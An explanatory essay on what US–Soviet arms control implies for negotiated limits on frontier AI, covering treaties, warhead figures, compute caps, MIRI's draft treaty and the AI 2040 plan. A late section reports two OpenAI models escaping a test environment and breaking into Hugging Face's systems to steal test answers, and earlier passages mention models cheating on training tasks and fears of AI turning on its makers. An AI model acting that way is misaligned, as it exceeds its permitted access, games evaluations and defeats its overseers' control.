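# What US–Soviet arms control implies for negotiated limits between AI powers

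## The US–Soviet record and how lessons are drawn from it

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. It can reduce arsenals, but it can also freeze a force at its present size, forbid one type of missile, or commit rivals to warn each other before a test. The most studied example is between the United States and the Soviet Union. They first discussed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and in 1972 they signed the first limits on their strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland.

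Researchers and officials now cite the US–Soviet record when they debate whether the United States and China, or a larger group of states, could agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Some see the twenty-six years between 1946 and 1972 as a reason to start talks at once. Others conclude from the same years that rivals sign only under certain conditions, and that those conditions do not yet hold for AI. Judging between these views requires knowing what the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, when they agreed it, and what they thought it was for.

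### The agreements and the arsenals

The table gives the main dates, with each treaty listed under the year it was signed. The two right-hand columns show each side's total nuclear warheads that year, including both long-range and short-range weapons.

| Year | Event | What it limited | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Proposals at the United Nations for international control of atomic energy | Nothing; they failed | 11 | 0 |
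| 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test | Nothing; it ended the US monopoly | 235 | 1 |
| 1963 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow; Limited Test Ban Treaty | Hotline: nothing. Treaty: nuclear tests anywhere except underground | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | 29,561 | 9,399 |
| 1972 | SALT I interim agreement; Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | SALT I: launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years. ABM Treaty: nationwide missile defence, banned | 26,516 | 14,478 |
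| 1979 | SALT II (never entered into force) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, at 2,400 a side, falling to 2,250 | 24,138 | 27,935 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all eliminated | 23,575 | 43,000 |
| 1991 | START I | Strategic forces, at 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers a side | 19,008 | 35,000 |
| 2010 | New START, with Russia | Strategic forces, at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all | – | – |
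| 2026 | New START expires on 5 February | No binding limit on either side's strategic forces remains | – | – |

The US figures from 1963 onwards are official end-of-fiscal-year counts, declassified and published in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The remaining figures are estimates by Robert Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, from a table reposted by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP India as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The Soviet figures deserve some caution because Moscow published almost nothing about its own forces, as Norris and Cochran (1997) explain in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, and US agencies disagreed about the totals. As a rough check, Norris and Kristensen's estimates of the US stockpile are within ten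 per cent of the official count for the years from 1963 to 1991 in the table. Their error on the Soviet side is probably larger.

The US stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) in 1972. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached an estimated 45,000 warheads, about three times its 1972 level. SALT I froze the number of launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles) but not the number of warheads, and over the following years both sides replaced single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several.

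The treaties also left out whole categories of weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, observe that arms control agreements have traditionally neither required the destruction of warheads nor covered short-range weapons and those in storage. Pentagon figures for January 1979, which Norris and Cochran reprint, give an idea of how much this left out. Strategic warheads made up about 9,200 of the roughly 24,000 warheads in the US stockpile and 5,000 of the roughly 28,000 in the Soviet one. Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon's public numbers were too low, but not by enough to close that gap. Some reductions also happened without a treaty. The American stockpile shrank by 5,300 warheads between 1991 and 1992, more than two years before START I entered into force, mainly because President George H. W. Bush unilaterally withdrew most short-range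 nuclear weapons.

New START was the last treaty in the series. In September 2025 Moscow offered to keep observing its numerical limits for a year after expiry, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but Washington had not replied when the treaty lapsed, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The day before it lapsed, President Putin said that both countries were free to choose their next steps. On the day itself, Trump said that the treaty had been badly negotiated and that he wanted a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). The two original parties therefore no longer have the kind of treaty that people cite as a model for AI.

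### What arms control is for

Much of the theory behind the treaties came from a group of American academics around 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set it out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) writes that the book reached members of the incoming Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

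Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and to reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. Disarmament may sometimes serve these aims, but it is not one of them. In an essay that *Daedalus* reprinted decades later, Schelling (2005) wrote that people had overlooked the large field of military collaboration with potential enemies because they thought only about disarmament.

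The idea that the two rivals had common interests in military policy was stranger at the time than it sounds now. The political scientist Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow shared a few interests. Schelling and Halperin went further and argued that these extended to military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Their reasoning implies that an American planner may have reason to want Soviet missiles to be hard to destroy, though Jervis remarks that the early literature rarely said so outright.

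Different agreements serve different aims. The hotline removed no weapons, but it served the first aim by giving leaders a way to clear up a misunderstanding before it led to war. Deep cuts in warheads serve the second. The ABM Treaty served the first aim and also the third, because it spared each side the expense of a national missile defence and of the extra missiles it would have wanted to overwhelm the other's. The aims can also conflict. A more accurate missile can destroy a military target with a smaller warhead and kill fewer civilians, which serves the second aim, but it is also better at destroying the enemy's missiles in their silos. A small calculation shows why that can make war more likely.

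### Two missile forces

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 single-warhead missiles, one per silo, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. A attempts a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. It fires all its missiles and destroys about 80 silos. B can then use its remaining 20 missiles for a second strike, which is retaliation by the side that was hit first. B destroys 20 cities, and A has no missiles left. If B struck first, it would suffer the same retaliation. The two therefore live in mutual vulnerability, meaning that each can devastate the other even after being struck first.

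If every missile instead carries three warheads, A can aim two warheads at each silo with only 67 missiles and hold the other 33 in reserve. Each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving, so about 4 of B's missiles remain. They carry 12 warheads, against 99 in A's reserve. Twelve warheads can still destroy twelve cities, so a sane government in A would probably hold back. But if A also has a missile defence that can stop 15 warheads, it can block B's entire second strike. With single-warhead missiles, 5 of B's warheads would have got through the same defence.

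B's generals can make the same calculation. If B has the same missiles and defence, each side does far better by firing first than by waiting. In a crisis, a government that wants peace may then attack because it believes the other is about to. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and Jervis identifies the effort to remove it as the central contribution of the early arms control writers. Strategic stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more.

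Both forces in the example had 100 launchers throughout, so a treaty that counted only launchers would have permitted the whole change. Cutting numbers does not necessarily help either. If each side goes down to 10 single-warhead missiles, a first strike by A leaves B with 2, which A's defence can easily stop. Hiding part of the force does help. If B keeps 30 of its 100 missiles on submarines that A cannot find, B can retaliate whatever happens to its silos.

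The two agreements of 1972 fit this reasoning well. The historian Cameron (2020) explains in *What History Can Teach* that the freeze on launchers made a disarming first strike extremely difficult, and the ban on nationwide defences left both countries open to retaliation. Schelling was less happy with what followed, and by 1985, Cameron reports, he was complaining that negotiators haggled over numbers of weapons while accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads available per target kept changing without limit.

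### What a limit on AI could be

People who speak of limits on AI have several quite different agreements in mind, and the nuclear precedents differ with them.

One possible limit is a cap on training compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, and a cap would set the most computation that anyone on a state's territory may use to train a single model. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, proposes restrictions on computing hardware as one way to check compliance with an AI agreement. The nearest precedent is SALT I, which limited missile launchers. Both limits apply to something the parties can count in place of what they fear, so the danger can grow while the limit is kept. A launcher could be fitted with more warheads, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same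 compute.

States could also ban a capability or a line of research. They might forbid building superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans in almost every field) or researching AI systems that design their own successors. The ABM and INF treaties were bans of this kind, but they applied to missiles and radars that an inspector or a satellite could recognise. AI capabilities and research are much harder to define. Lamberth and Scharre liken a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", and think prohibitions on particular military applications have a better chance.

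Rules on military use would govern what armed forces do with AI without restricting the technology itself. One example would be a promise to keep AI out of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. The US–Soviet treaties offer limited guidance here because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, they restricted what each side developed and built in peacetime and did not regulate conduct in war. Older cases of wartime restraint are more relevant, and some are discouraging. Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

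The mildest proposals would require a state to notify its rival, for example before a very large training run or after a dangerous accident. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, separate such confidence-building measures from arms control proper because these measures reduce risk through openness and involve no agreed ceiling. The US–Soviet hotline of 1963 was a similar measure.

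People probably disagree about what the Cold War implies for AI partly because they are picturing different items on this list. Rough equality between the rivals might be essential for a cap on compute but irrelevant to a duty to report accidents. A claim about "AI arms control" in general is hard to test until its author says which kind of agreement it concerns.

### What one case can support

Fujimoto and Benz reason from nuclear history as many authors do. After a paragraph on the Cold War competition and the treaties that followed, they remark that a reader could replace nuclear weapons with AI and see a similar history unfolding. They then list differences that make the substitution doubtful: private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear weapons; AI is digital; and it changes fast enough to outpace a slow negotiation.

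Such comparisons are now common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw conclusions about AI, drawn from searches of academic databases and the web. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics usually object that the two technologies are too different. Hatz accepts most of the differences but replies that much of this work does not depend on the two being closely alike.

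Some of these authors borrow vocabulary from nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, reworked mutual assured destruction into a theory in which states deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. Others draw warnings from it. Several blame the failure of the American plan of 1946 partly on Soviet suspicion that it would make the US lead permanent, and they advise against AI proposals with the same flaw. Hatz also finds that the history makes bold ideas easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. On this view, it is also useful to learn where a nuclear institution would fail for AI, for example because software is harder to inspect than uranium.

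This is a fair defence, with two reservations. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in some depth, so the 43 probably underrepresent writers who dismiss the comparison altogether. More seriously, the defence does not cover the claims people disagree about most. "Rivals sign only when they are roughly equal" is a causal claim. Applying it to AI requires showing that equality helped to produce the 1972 treaties, and then that it would have the same effect on governments bargaining over AI. The second step depends on a similarity between the two cases that the other uses of the analogy do not need.

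The first step is also difficult, because there was only one Cold War. Hatz reports this objection from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the 1946 proposals. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in launchers, and each country had more than a thousand in place. Satellites could photograph missile silos, several smaller agreements were already in force, and the Nixon White House had a secret channel to Moscow. Any of these conditions may have been essential or incidental. If there had been a second pair of nuclear superpowers, a historian could check whether they reached a treaty without one of them.

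Hatz, drawing on Toby Ord, also points out that there is no counterfactual. Nobody can rerun the 1970s without the ABM Treaty to see whether a war breaks out. Fujimoto and Benz write that arms control has "demonstrably" made armed conflict less likely, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The superpowers did not fight a nuclear war, which could be because the treaties worked, because deterrence would have sufficed without them, or because both sides were lucky.

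The surviving record probably overrepresents successes too. Signed treaties leave texts, negotiating archives and diplomats' memoirs, while a proposal abandoned inside a Moscow ministry may have left a memorandum that no outsider has read. Everyone who studies the period also lives in a world where its gambles did not end in catastrophe, which can make its policies look wiser than they were.

Historians disagree about what the treaties were for. Cameron argues that the search for strategic stability cannot by itself explain them. In Cameron's account, US leaders also used arms control to contain other dangers that they found Moscow largely shared: a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to many more states, and growing restlessness among both sides' allies. Gavin doubts that Washington pursued stability consistently at all. In July 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis and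 in the same year as *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling wrote a paper for President Kennedy on using nuclear weapons in a war of nerves, in which each detonation would send a message about risk. Gavin sees both the pursuit of stability and this willingness to exploit nuclear risk in American policy for years afterwards, and questions whether stability is always the right goal for the United States in its technological rivalry with China. Drawing the lesson from the Cold War that rivals must first agree on stability therefore means taking a side in this dispute.

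A single case can still refute a claim that is too broad. The United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963, yet the two signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that year, so unequal rivals do sometimes sign agreements. Stockpile totals cannot show whether unequal rivals would accept ceilings on the forces themselves, which is a narrower question. Better evidence comes from what each government asked for in negotiations, what it refused, and what had changed by the time it agreed.

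## The case for negotiating now: small steps, or limits before the capability exists

People who favor immediate US–Chinese negotiations over AI tend to draw one of two lessons from the Cold War. Some stress that Washington and Moscow began by setting up crisis lines and addressing a few shared dangers, and think the AI powers should begin the same way. Others think the superpowers were able to build their arsenals first and limit them later, but that nobody will get that chance with superintelligence, so limits should be agreed before it exists.

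### Talks first

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) gave an early version of the first view. Henry Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser when the United States signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They observe that the superpowers found "islands of shared interests" while each was still trying to gain nuclear superiority. Neither wanted more states to acquire the bomb. Each could also suffer if terrorists or rogue actors seized a weapon in the other's country, so the two governments told each other how they guarded their arsenals. They stopped testing in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Limits on launchers and missile defence came later, once both recognised that mutual vulnerability was inescapable.

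For AI, Kissinger and Allison proposed a private conversation between Presidents Biden and Xi around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round through track two diplomacy (unofficial talks among experts and former officials). In the longer run, governments with advanced AI programmes would negotiate an international framework and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

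They expected the opportunity to be short, because only two countries could then train the most advanced models and AI was developing too quickly for negotiations that lasted decades. But they opposed the more drastic proposals of 2023, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI. They thought these ideas repeated failed proposals from the nuclear era by requiring leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They wrote that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Their own plan is hard to reconcile with their warning about speed, because it sets a date only for an initial summit and not for the advisory group or formal negotiations that would follow.

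The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and little came of it. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought on the eve of President Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing that a second attempt could go better. By then Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had said that the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. This is decent evidence that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence about what the Chinese leadership would agree to.

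Singer would start with how to test models before release. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but would not share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge of biology that goes into some models. American companies would advise their government, because they know the systems best and an official might otherwise give away a trade secret by accident. Singer rejects two larger deals outright. One is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The other is a grand bargain to relax the whole competition, which Singer considers neither realistic nor desirable.

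At the Beijing summit the two presidents agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and commentators began to argue about its purpose. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, makes the most modest proposal. Technical experts from government agencies on both sides would meet often and share what they know about a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Each country would test its models because it thought testing sensible, whatever the other did, and neither would have to trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie.

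MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy, which each had its own reasons to follow. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep open models, export controls and Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda. Chinese developers release most of their models openly, so Beijing would see American pressure on open models as an attempt to hold back its industry on the pretext of safety.

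Other supporters of the dialogue want it to lead further, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite two of them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to build a mechanism for managing crises and draw red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals ask too much of the next phase. They accept that red lines might come up eventually, once a gradual process has restored some trust, but they do not want the parties to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They think any wider forum that grew out of the talks should stay strictly non-regulatory.

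People who favour starting with talks may see them as the first step toward a treaty or as a substitute for one. Kissinger and Allison wanted the talks to lead eventually to an international agency. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider the talks worthwhile even if nothing followed from them, much as the hotline would have been worth installing even if the superpowers had never signed SALT I.

### Why some want limits first

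The second view starts from the fact that a nuclear missile does nothing until someone launches it. This made late agreements possible. The United States and the Soviet Union could build tens of thousands of warheads, frighten each other for two decades, and still have functioning governments to negotiate limits. People who want limits on superintelligence before anyone builds it think late agreements would not be possible with AI, for two separate reasons.

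One is loss of control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers do not know how to align a superintelligence, meaning to give it goals that match human intentions. A modern model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of internal numbers set by an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals a model has, or reliably give it particular ones. The paper also notes that developers have not solved much easier versions of the problem, since users can still trick models into producing forbidden output and models sometimes cheat on their training tasks. If a system cleverer than any human pursued goals that nobody had chosen, governments might no longer be able to impose a limit.

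The other reason is the risk of monopoly. Even if the system obeyed its owner, a government or company that controlled the only superintelligence might gain an economic and military advantage that no rival could match. The rival would then have little to offer in exchange for restraint, and the owner would have little reason to accept limits. The Soviet Union had its own atomic bomb by 1949, four years after the United States. Holders of the second view doubt that the loser of a race to superintelligence would have that long to catch up.

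Both reasons also bear on whether a leading state would agree to limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, made this point in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo said nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the country that owns them than AI will be, because an accidental explosion at home is very unlikely and a president cannot use warheads to become a dictator. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers, and fears that whoever controlled them could end American democracy. As of 2026 it is far from clear that governments share these beliefs, but if they came to, a leading state that signed a limit would give up something dangerous to itself as well as an advantage over its rival.

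None of this shows that governments must agree limits now rather than wait until the danger is close. Scher and colleagues give three reasons against waiting. First, nobody can reliably predict at what point a model will become dangerous, so a government that meant to stop just short of that point might go past it. Second, once someone has trained a dangerous model, an agreement would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would need much more intrusive inspection. Third, an agreement becomes harder to check with each year of delay, because chips keep spreading and states may start to build secret data centres as they come to see what is at stake.

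### A halt enforced through chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere while leaving people free to use existing AI.

The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states would then join, and some might later gain seats on the council. The authors want nearly every country to join because they do not think a smaller agreement would hold. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped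 but others did not, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft's main limit is on the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
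|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports all code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The authors deliberately set the limit below existing practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, to train DeepSeek-V3, which the authors counted as near the state of the art in August 2025. They defend the low limit by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

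Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on computation without knowing where the chips are, so the draft also restricts hardware. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility and open that facility to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The authors chose this size because a cheat using a smaller cluster would have to run it without interruption for at least two years to train one forbidden model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and roughly two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which training is banned outright.

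That protection would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 16 chips today would need about five next year and, after three years, less than one. Inspectors would eventually have to search for single computers. The draft therefore bans research that produces such improvements. Scher and colleagues call the ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible to enforce because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. If a state carried on regardless, the other parties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its projects.

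The proposed agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and a single globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. That could take decades. The proposal concedes that the halt would end the United States' lead and might expose sensitive information, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

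For this reason MIRI's researchers also describe a staged route, which starts with measures to build confidence and transparency and works up to the full text. They say that arms control agreements have historically come about in stages. The first stage looks much like what Singer or Triolo might ask for, but MIRI's researchers have already written the last stage and think its substance is essential.

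Their precedent for banning a technology before it exists is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that forbids lasers designed to blind people. It shows that states can renounce a weapon early. But blinding lasers were never likely to decide a contest between great powers, so the protocol is not a counterexample to Kissinger and Allison's claim, which was about technologies that a state believes its survival may depend on.

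### A slower road to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes another agreement, Plan A. The project was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Plan A is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Plan A* considers a permanent halt and rejects it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements break down. START and New START together lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A state that had hidden some of its chips would also get closer to a dangerous system each year. And as chips and training methods improve, laboratories too small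 to find would become able to train one.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes first steps that resemble MIRI's: each country declares its computing infrastructure, the whole world pauses new training runs, and a long negotiation follows. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is manageable because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. The governments trace existing chips through sales records and power consumption, and *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of them. The chips go into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may enter. The plan calculates that a state that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

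Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together, at the same rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems, under heavy guard, work on the alignment problem for several years. Around 2040, if people are confident that the systems are trustworthy, governments give them the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make ordinary policy, and superintelligence is developed later.

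Under Plan A, the United States and China would sign first, and every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies, which would have to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told the news outlet Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. Plan A would also have states limit their economic growth to one doubling a year, by sharing out and trading a capped quantity of compute. Otherwise growth alone could upset the balance between them. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to the Chinese in ten years.

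Plan A includes some strange provisions in case the agreement fails. Compute would keep accumulating during the years of restraint, so a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that this adds little danger if an unrestrained race is almost certain to end in human extinction anyway. But if the risk would have been 10%, partly because a shortage of chips slowed everyone down, the extra compute could make things much worse than if nobody had signed. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a government that broke the deal would lose the compute it had gained under it. Each country would give its rival a switch that disables any data centre built after the agreement, or would build the new ones where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The United States might build in Mongolia,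 for example, and China in Canada.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of the same interview with Kokotajlo, reports that the plan's authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become badly impaired within ten years. That is a high risk for a plan that needs roughly ten years to work. Plan A also allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, in which case it would face the same risk of collapse that its authors cite against a permanent halt.

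Friedman mainly objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. The authors partly accept this, since they wrote America as a country that makes only good choices. They took more care over China's motives. In the story, Chinese leaders share some of the same fears, and an enforced tie suits them because China is behind. Kokotajlo has since changed the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. On this view, slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who build largely on American advances.

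The nearest treaty comparison Kokotajlo accepts is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not SALT I, as a case in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. Kokotajlo prefers the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War as a comparison for how Plan A would feel in practice. The two countries had been close to enemies, and Soviet agents spied on the American bomb project throughout, yet their staffs planned the war together and were constantly in touch. That alliance had a common enemy, so the comparison works only if both AI powers come to see uncontrolled AI as one.

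### Scientists, companies and employees

Some proposals favor small steps but share the urgency of those who want limits before the capability exists. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) define anticipatory arms control as the search for restraint before a technology has taken military forms or become hard to restrict. They agree with MIRI that the opportunity is closing, because an AI system becomes much harder to remove once nuclear planners have adopted it. But they doubt that older kinds of treaty suit AI, because those treaties limited things that states could define and monitor, while AI may do most of its damage by changing other systems, such as the software commanders use to judge whether an attack is under way.

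Shaw and colleagues want a standing forum. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where all three work, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The organisers released seven principles, among them that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks. They plan a second conference for April 2027. Their model is Pugwash, a series of conferences founded in 1957 at which scientists discussed the nuclear danger. Shaw and colleagues confine themselves to nuclear and biological weapons and largely leave superintelligence aside. They think the public debate pays too much attention to human extinction at one extreme and a terrorist's bomb at the other.

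On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the letter.

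The signatories were still a small minority of the staff. A rough count that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. They also asked for less than many headlines suggested. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. Worry had grown because of a recent accident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

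People on both sides of the argument about timing could support this request. Kokotajlo became more hopeful after it appeared. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was too soft. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but begin their joint statement by praising how the bridge could improve commutes. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

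The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out in an August report on the letter that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It proposed a conditional version, in which experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research carry severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move staff and chips to safety work or customer products only if the company crossed such a threshold. The institute also wants Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to draft guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped to keep such aims out of the dialogue. In the same report, the institute recommends tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead, arguing that this would give the United States more time and leverage.

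In September 2026, American state lawmakers who had written AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for governments to act, in a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### The history each view needs

The case for talks as a first step toward limits depends on the small agreements of the 1960s having helped produce the strategic limits of 1972. The hotline and the test ban might have taught the two governments how to negotiate, or shown each that the other kept its word. If they merely came earlier, a dialogue about testing AI models may not lead to limits. Kissinger and Allison's argument also requires that leaders' private conversations and unofficial meetings of experts made a difference, and that the whole sequence can run much faster than it did between 1946 and 1972. MacCarthy and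 Schonander's argument requires only that technical exchange between rivals reduces danger by itself.

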